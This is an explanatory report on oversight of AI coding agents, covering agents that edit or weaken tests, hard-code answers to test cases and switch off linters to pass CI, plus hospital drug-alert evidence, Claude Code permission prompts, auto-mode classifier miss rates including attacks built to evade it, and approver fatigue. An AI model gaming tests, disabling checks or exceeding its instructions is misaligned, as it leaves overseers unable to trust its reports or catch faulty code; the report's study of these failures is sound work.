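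The study's main result is that existing tests miss much of the code that agents change. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. An agent doesn't need to tamper with a test that never runs its code, and a gate that relies on the existing tests would let most of those Python changes through whether they worked or not. About half of the pull requests that changed the code included no test changes. When agents did change tests in Python pull requests, coverage of their new code improved in only 22.5% of cases.

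Someone can still merge a change that fails a check. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 6,819 merged pull requests from agents, comparing each project's core developers (its most active contributors) with everyone else.

| Checks on merged agent work | Core developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
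| None run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The columns don't add up to 100%, and Cynthia and colleagues don't explain the rest. They also don't compare the agents' changes with human-written ones, and they acknowledge that some failures may have been unrelated to the agent's work. Still, many projects evidently treat a failed check as a warning that doesn't block a merge. A person made each of these merges, but the figures don't show whether that person had read the failure and accepted it, as the head of customer service did with her waiver.

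### Two builds with weaker checks

Besides tests, many projects run linters, programs that look for poor style and likely mistakes. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, describe a pull request that Claude Code created for a project called coder. The build failed because the linter didn't work with a newer version of the programming language Go. A later revision updated the linter, reduced the number of checks it ran, and let the build continue even if the linter reported failures, so the linter only flagged problems instead of refusing changes.

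This change came after the agent's first submission, so it may not be a case of an agent lowering the standard. Watanabe and colleagues present it as a manual repair of the agent's work and don't say who made it. People often used Claude for such revisions too, and it was a co-author in 41.1% of the revised pull requests in the study and of 34.1% of the revision commits (saved sets of changes). It's therefore unclear from the paper whether a person made this change alone or with the agent's help. The revision was meant to be temporary, until somebody could make a full repair.

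Claude's involvement is clearer in a commit from another project, shown on Coveralls, a service that tracks how much of a project's code its tests cover. The commit lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as co-author and switches off five linters "to make CI pass". CI, or continuous integration, is the set of automatic checks that run on each proposed change. According to the commit message, the linters were reporting 116 old problems unrelated to the current upgrade, including 10 security warnings.

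Turning off the linters may well have been sensible, since repairing 116 old problems could have delayed the upgrade for weeks. But new problems of the same kinds will also get through, and the message includes no date for switching the linters back on. A waiver limited to the 116 old problems would have let the linters keep catching new ones.

### Regressions over many rounds of maintenance

A pull request can look fine and still make the next one harder. SWE-CI, a benchmark whose creators include researchers at Alibaba, tests agents over a series of changes to the same software. Each task starts from an old version of a real project and takes its tests from a later version. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which one agent studies the failing tests and the code and writes down what the software still needs, a second agent changes the code, and the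 tests run again. The cycle repeats until all the tests pass or the agents reach the round limit. The published release has 226 tasks.

This design exposes a weakness that a one-off task can't, because agents that build a feature clumsily in the second round may have to break it to add another in the fifth. *SWE-CI* (March 2026) tested 20 models from eight providers and concludes that current models still struggle to maintain code quality over a long series of changes and are particularly weak at controlling regressions. It doesn't cover models released since then.

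An agent that causes a regression in SWE-CI has failed to meet the standard, not lowered it. But the more regressions an agent causes, the more often it faces a failing test that it could edit instead of fixing the code. Quality also declined in real projects that adopted Cursor, according to a study that Milanese and colleagues cite. Development sped up only temporarily, while the code's complexity and the number of linter-style warnings rose and stayed higher.

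### Three explanations

An agent may edit a test because its training rewarded passing tests, because its instructions conflicted, or because it had good reason to think the test was wrong. These causes need different remedies, and the experiments partly distinguish between them.

Clear instructions nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on the short problems, but agents also cheated when their instructions didn't explicitly conflict. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests. The next version dropped the demand to pass, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. However, repeated reports of failed tests may have had much the same effect as an order to pass them.

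In the main SWE-bench experiment, agents had instructions to stop if a test was flawed, but the software kept reporting failures and prompting them to try again. When agents could end the run by handing the task over to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 45 percentage points. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore came from the way the experiment was set up. The setup doesn't explain Opus 4.1's cheating well, because its rate changed much less.

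How a model cheats helps test the third explanation. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a requirement in a test and added a comment explaining why the original requirement made no sense in Python. The comment was correct because the researchers had deliberately made that test wrong. The model's mistake was editing the test when its instructions forbade it.

On SWE-bench tasks with one changed test, OpenAI's models cheated mostly by writing code that gives a false answer only on the test case. Good judgement about the test can't explain this, because an agent that had correctly identified a bad test would have no reason to build the bad answer into the program. Edited tests are harder to interpret because Zhong and colleagues put them all in one category, whether the edit corrected the test or only weakened it.

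The evidence about training is less direct, because none of these experiments trained a model in two different ways and compared the results. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that comes closer, in which Denison and colleagues trained models in simple settings where tricks earned rewards. The models then used other tricks in more complex settings, and some altered the program that calculated their reward. This shows that training can produce such behaviour, but not how much of GPT-5's or Sol's behaviour training explains. Sol's use of source code containing the answer fits this explanation better than the other two, because the task didn't allow it and METR doesn't suggest that the test was wrong.

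In a benchmark that Milanese and colleagues cite, three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed and no longer checked the right behaviour. The agents worked by responding to failures, so a test that passed gave them no reason to change it. This is a reason to doubt that agents change tests mainly because they judge them to be wrong.

### When the agent is right about the test

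Suppose the shop's written policy allows refunds for 28 days and a test allows them for 30. An agent can report the mismatch, but it can't tell from the code which period the shop wants, because the policy may be out of date or the test may contain a typo. Someone responsible for refunds has to decide, and an agent that edits the test first makes that decision for them.

Approval is needed even when the agent is right, because someone has to check that it is. Agents can give convincing reasons for bad changes, such as the claim of backward compatibility. If agents could correct tests whenever they had a good reason, the agent blocked by a test would decide whether its own reason was good.

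The agent doesn't need a separate approval if a person has already made the decision. If the head of customer service has approved a move from 30 days to 28, the agent can update the test as part of that work. The person who reviews the pull request only has to check that the new test matches her decision. The same applies when an approved change removes a feature and the agent deletes the feature's tests.

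Reviewers can't always tell whether an agent was right to change a test. Cynthia and colleagues describe a developer who asked GitHub's Copilot agent to convert a set of tests for a user interface. After several failed attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match what the interface actually did. This may have been correct, since the task was to change the tests, but it would also have hidden any fault in the interface. The developer merged the work with two other checks still failing.

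Approving every test edit separately would take a lot of time. Of the 4,882 agent pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues examined, 1,500 (31%) modified existing tests. Software can reduce the number of edits a person has to review by running the old tests on the new code. If an old test fails and the agent has edited or deleted it, a person should see both versions and the agent's reason. If the old test still passes, the new code didn't need the edit. The agent can then reword or reorganise the test without asking, but a person should approve deleting it or making it less demanding, because either would weaken the check on later changes. New tests can go in without separate approval, provided the old ones stay.

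## Drug alerts in hospitals: warnings compared with hard stops

Many software projects merge changes that have failed a check, but their records can't show what would have happened if the check had blocked the merge. Hospitals have tested a similar kind of block on prescriptions. Their software compares each order with a database of known dangers and can either warn the doctor or refuse the order. This doesn't require AI, so the results are evidence about how people respond to warnings and blocks, not about AI systems.

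### From information to refusal

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely when taken with warfarin. The ordering program finds the pair in its database and interrupts the doctor with a message. Such messages describe the interaction and its possible consequences, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Similar checks cover allergies, duplicate prescriptions and excessive doses.

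Alerts come in three strengths:

| Alert | What the doctor must do to continue | Closest equivalent in a software gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passive information | Nothing | A line in a log |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the warning, sometimes with a reason | A flag that someone has to click away |
| Hard stop | Get someone else to lift the block, if the system allows it | A refusal, with or without a waiver |

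The last row follows the definition in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018), where a hard stop is an alert that either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more broadly, for any alert that demands a response, which would include some of the soft stops in the table. Comparing studies by what the software did is therefore safer than relying on the terms they use.

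### How often doctors override warnings

A doctor overrides an alert by confirming the order despite it. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reprints a 2006 review in which she and her colleagues examined 17 papers. In those papers, doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Warnings of a serious overdose were an exception, and in one hospital doctors overrode only 27% of them. But a higher danger rating didn't reliably lower the override rate. In a study of primary care, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction warnings and 85% of the least serious.

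Later studies found much the same. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reported that a hospital's software produced 7,098 interaction alerts for 92,272 orders, and that doctors overrode 92% of the alerts.

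An override rate of 92% could mean that doctors are careless or that most of the warnings are useless. To find out which, researchers have experts examine the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In two of the studies van der Sijs reviewed, more than a third of the alerts were wrong. In one, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. The other study, of doses for patients with kidney problems, was less reassuring, because doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts.

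Poly and colleagues found that the results varied widely, even for alerts of the same type:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

Estimates of how many drug-interaction overrides are justified vary too widely to support a general claim. In two studies of intensive care in 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of these overrides appropriate. Each research team chose its own criteria, so some of the difference may come from the criteria rather than the doctors' decisions. A common reason for overriding was "will monitor", which many reviewers accepted, but such an override is safe only if somebody does the monitoring.

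Most overrides do no visible harm. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts, and many of these events would have been hard to prevent. But in Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug events.

### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. Doctors who get too many alerts lose time and concentration, and start to ignore important warnings. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm.

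Some evidence supports this. In a British survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. At a teaching hospital in Boston, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. But van der Sijs found no clear relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, perhaps because there were so few studies. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers research up to April 2023. It found moderate evidence that override rates are high but very weak evidence that alert fatigue is widespread, though it notes that studies outside the review may provide stronger evidence.

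Hospitals could reduce false alarms by switching off the drug alerts that doctors override most. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists at a Dutch hospital which of 24 such alerts it could safely drop. Switching them off for the whole hospital proved problematic, because departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients and doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, so a surgeon might learn something from an alert that a heart specialist doesn't need.

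Using more information about each patient looks more promising. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients, in which the system that used details from medical records produced 93% fewer alerts and was also better at identifying real problems. Well-chosen warnings can also change more decisions. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about newer anticoagulants. The designers included only recommendations with clear expert support and tested the alerts with users first. Doctors changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34.2%). That is a good result for a warning, though about two-thirds of the orders went through unchanged.

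### A randomised trial of a near-hard stop

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested whether a hard stop would work better. They chose the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim). Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications, and Strom considered this one of the very few interactions proven to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation. The choice favoured the hard stop, since doctors had less reason than usual to regard the alert as trivial.

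The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals and involved 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians and the rest nurse practitioners. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the new alert. If one of these clinicians ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, the program displayed a window saying that it could not process the order.

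HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways a clinician could get past the block. One was to state in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weakened immune systems. The other was to bypass the program and phone a pharmacist. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because of these exceptions. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber, which was the hospitals' existing safeguard.

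The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The desired response was about four times as common with the block. After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would go ahead with the combination were 0.12 times those in the control group. The 95% confidence interval was 0.045 to 0.33, and even its upper end represents a large reduction.

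But the block also delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm".

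The same board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously help that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead only with monitoring for harm, which revealed the delays. If the hospitals had installed the block for everyone, as the board's first view implied, they might have noticed the fall in dangerous orders but missed the four patients.

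### What the trial measured

The ten-minute measure counted every abandoned order as a success, whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed it. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. So the block stopped roughly 85 more orders and caused four known delays. It is impossible to say whether the block did more good than harm without knowing how many of those 85 patients would have bled.

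The control group complicates the comparison between warning and refusing, because its members got a phone call instead of an on-screen warning. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), studied warfarin combined with a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen. It compared an alert that required a response with a commercial alert that didn't. From the two trials, AHRQ concludes that the soft stop, which required a response, was ineffective, while the near-hard stop greatly reduced the dangerous combination. However, the trials used different pairs of drugs, and doctors may have worried less about the painkillers.

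The on-screen exception covered only one reason for giving the antibiotic. Anyone with a different reason had to phone, and a refused order stays refused until someone acts. Penn Medicine says that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients, so the designers could expect legitimate exceptions from the start. After the trial, when someone at the hospitals ordered both drugs, a pharmacist would call to discuss whether to change the prescription.

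### Other evidence on hard stops

The review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 articles on hard stops in medicine. Hard stops improved the process of care, such as whether doctors ordered the right test, in 79% of the studies that measured it, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Patients' health improved in only half of the studies that measured it.

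Only four studies compared hard and soft stops directly. The hard stop did better in three, including one in which it saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two kinds of alert did not differ in effect, and both did better than no alert. None of the four compared rates of adverse events. This is a serious gap, because Strom's trial suggests that a hard stop can both change behaviour more and cause new harm.

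People also worked around hard stops. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a standard form, and some stopped using the form. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to avoid the block. Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often chose the quickest way to finish it, even if their answers contradicted other records. Like the coding agents that edited their tests, they passed the check without doing what it was meant to ensure. Staff accepted hard stops more readily when the stops were rare, or when hospitals had involved staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

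A more successful hard stop required doctors to screen patients for hepatitis B, a liver infection that chemotherapy can reactivate, before treatment. In a study summarised by AHRQ, screening rose from 40.2% to 99.3%, the share of patients who received preventive drugs rose from 39.2% to 95.8%, and severe flare-ups became less common. This rule had an advantage over the one in Philadelphia because almost any patient about to start chemotherapy can safely have a blood test. The rule would therefore seldom be wrong, and doctors could comply without giving up the treatment.

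Later research has not settled how often hard stops do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, but it cites the four delays in Strom's trial as a warning. It also describes an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose afterward. So an alert that is right about most patients can still do harm when doctors follow it.

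### When a refusal does more good than a warning

Whether to refuse or warn depends on how often the rule is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of alerts for which the patient really shouldn't have the drug. Suppose that replacing a warning with a hard stop prevents an additional share *a* of these bad orders but delays an additional share *b* of the good ones. If a bad order does harm *H* on average and a needless delay does harm *D*, the hard stop reduces total harm when

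*q* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *D*.

In one review that AHRQ cites, most estimates put the share of clinically relevant alerts between 20% and 40%. If *q* is 30% and the stop blocks good and bad orders equally often (*a* = *b*), a bad order must do at least 2.3 times as much harm as a delay to justify the stop. If a good exception route cuts *b* to a quarter of *a*, that ratio falls to about 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a hospital shouldn't turn all its warnings into hard stops. Most of the refusals would be mistakes, and many patients would wait for drugs they needed.

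The exception route has to be easier to use for good orders than for bad ones. If it is too easy, everyone uses it and the hard stop becomes a soft stop, which reduces *a*. If it is too difficult, doctors give up on orders that patients need, which increases *b*. Strom's team deliberately made its route inconvenient. Asking for a specific reason that a pharmacist can check would separate good orders from bad ones better than making every doctor work equally hard. Designers of software waivers face the same choice.

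### Where the comparison with software fails

The largest difference is how much harm a delay can do. A patient whose prescription is refused can be left without treatment, and three days without it may be dangerous. Refusing a new model version usually only postpones an improvement, so *D* is much smaller and a hard stop is easier to justify. The exceptions are urgent repairs and updates to software that treats patients.

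Doctors also know things about their patients that aren't in the drug database, such as that someone has taken both drugs safely for years, so many of their overrides are reasonable. A manager who wants to waive a failed test may know only the test results, in which case her reasons for waiving it are weaker. Her mistake could also affect every user rather than a single patient.

Finally, alerts interrupt doctors throughout the day, but most organisations promote a new model only occasionally, so an approver is less likely to dismiss a refusal out of habit. The hospital evidence on fatigue is more relevant to people who must approve an AI agent's actions one after another.

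## Permission prompts: what people do when they are asked often

Hospital software interrupts a doctor only when an order matches a known danger. A coding agent that must ask before it acts also interrupts for harmless actions, so most of its requests should get a yes. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

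### What the person sees

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes Claude Code's original default, under which the agent could read files in its working folder but had to ask before it changed code or systems. Before running a command, the agent pauses and shows the command to the developer, who can approve it, reject it or tell the agent not to ask again.

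A developer can't always tell from the text of a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remove old build files and rebuild a program. It proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a separate file. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, and in another they delete the source code and its history. Because the command is the same in both, a developer could read all of it and still approve deleting the source code without knowing it.

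Their alternative is to take a snapshot of the project, run the command in isolation and report its effects to an AI approver, which keeps the result or undoes it. They tested this on tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a harmful tool. With their method, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, and the approver blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. No people took part in the test, but a report of effects should help a human approver for the same reason.

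### High approval rates

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different users or prompts. The company thinks that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If a share *b* of requests are bad, and a user rejects a share *c* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, the rejection rate is

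*r* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

Someone who rejects 3% of requests may be getting 3% bad requests and catching them all, getting 10% bad requests and catching three in ten, or rejecting 3% at random. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The gap between 39% and 3% is only weak evidence of carelessness, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted, and most developers can judge a plan more easily than a line of shell code (typed commands to the operating system).

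The approval rate also leaves out requests that users no longer see. By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People become less willing to approve each step as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent).

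Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many dangers users averted. The most common reason for interrupting that The Decoder lists was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Someone who approves each action also has less need to interrupt. And a user who watches instead of approving actions beforehand may step in too late to stop a file from being deleted.

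Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer can inspect the finished code thoroughly and still miss that a command exposed a password along the way, because the code may show no trace of it.

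Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report often approving something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use might otherwise have explained it, by leading people both to hear of more problems and to approve more quickly. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

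Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. These developers may just be more careful, but the pattern also fits the idea that approvers do better when they have something concrete to check.

### Auto mode

Anthropic responded by having another AI model decide on most requests. This auto mode began as an option, and on 14 August 2026 the company started making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). People can still choose manual approval.

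In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can review and reverse the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

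A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. If the block stands, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
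| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the long-run miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

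Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks built to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully.

### Whether people catch wrong recommendations

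Few people may read that carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Approving an agent's bad command resembles an error of commission, because the person goes along with a command the agent has already picked.

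*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the best-known summary of experiments on people working with AI. It combined 106 experiments and predates most use of coding agents. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better than the person, but when the person was better, the combination did better than either alone. However, an average over all answers is weak evidence about the rare, serious errors that an approver is there to stop.

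People accept bad recommendations partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Permission prompts also make approving easier than rejecting, since a developer can approve with one click but may have to work out an alternative after rejecting.

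*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they decide before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order with participants from the US Military Academy and the general public, who made an identification and then received AI advice. The rate of switching to wrong advice was below 10% in both groups. A developer can hardly predict every command an agent will propose, but before opening the results for version 8, an approver at the shop could easily write down the largest rise in refund errors she would accept.

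Giving people more time may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that findings conflict on whether time pressure increases it.

Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that operated websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They were less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

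### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested permission prompts more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the program replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run even if approved. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

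Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, from which the full comparison follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this case, there was little support for the common argument that people should be kept alongside software to catch what it misses.

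Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when in the session each tester saw that command.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so a developer guarding a company's database might do much better. Anthropic sells the product and doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

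A smaller experiment found people much more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action themselves, some relied on a model's review, and others set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

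The published counts imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the model about 54%, and people with their own rules about 40%. The 60% is far above the testers' 13.6%, perhaps because bad requests made up more than a third of the total, or because an unwanted purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which reason mattered more.

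The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people stopped less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the overreach when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. So reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically make people examine the remaining ones more closely.

### A thousand requests an hour

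Suppose the shop runs 50 agents, each of which makes 20 requests an hour. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 requests, an hour's requests take 8.3 hours to review. The shop would need nine people reviewing constantly without breaks. One person could keep up by spending three seconds on each request, but that is seldom enough time to judge it.

Each of the nine would reach 50 prompts in less than half an hour. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, 40 dangerous requests would arrive in a 40-hour week. People who caught 13.6% of them would stop about five and approve the other 35. A classifier that caught 89% would stop about 36. Both rates come from Anthropic's test and could be quite different at the shop.

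Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to examine how many requests to send to a tiring reviewer. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. After *n* requests, with *n* above 25, reliability is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25)).

In a simulation that assumed reviewers tire as they receive more requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received all 125 test actions. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% got through. The benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages don't predict what real reviewers would do. But if people do tire this way, every harmless request makes a later dangerous one more likely to pass.

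The shop could instead reserve individual approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 50 agents would make eight such requests an hour, and one person could spend seven minutes on each. Claude classified the actions in the study, and the shop's agents might take more irreversible ones, so the shop would have to measure its own rate.

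Many developers would welcome fewer, better-timed requests. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Promoting a new agent version is a natural milestone. Suppose it happens once a week, and the head of customer service spends an hour reviewing prepared evidence, including which tasks the new version fixed and which it broke. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every permission request would take 333 hours that week. Her decision affects how all 50 agents handle the next 40,000 requests. She also has time to ask for another test, which someone with 30 seconds per request doesn't.

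None of these experiments tested a decision of that kind, so the claim that people improve such decisions remains an inference. The evidence prepared for an approver can also leave out an important fault, as it did when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o. The case for human approval is strongest when decisions are few and serious and the approver has enough information to judge them. For frequent, routine commands, an automatic check with rules chosen by a person is the better safeguard.

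### Testing approvers with planted faults

An organisation can test its approvers by planting requests it knows are bad. The software shows these among real requests but never carries them out. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Asking approvers whether they are paying attention is less reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews with 12 people, reports that lapses in oversight often happened without the person noticing.

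Some planted faults should be subtle. An obviously destructive command tests only whether the approver is reading, whereas a harmless-looking command that runs a harmful file tests whether the prompt provides enough information. The test also needs safe requests that look alarming, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Planted faults should be rare, since people may look harder if they expect one in every three requests. Placing some faults early in a shift and others late would reveal fatigue.

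A few catches in a row are weak evidence that an approver is reliable. Someone who catches 90% of faults in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so 29 straight catches are good evidence of a rate above 90%. Ten in a row are equally good evidence only of a rate above about 74%. If software checks the same requests, an approver who catches only what the software already blocks adds delay but no protection. The organisation should therefore also count how many of the software's misses the approver catches, as the table of Anthropic's results does.

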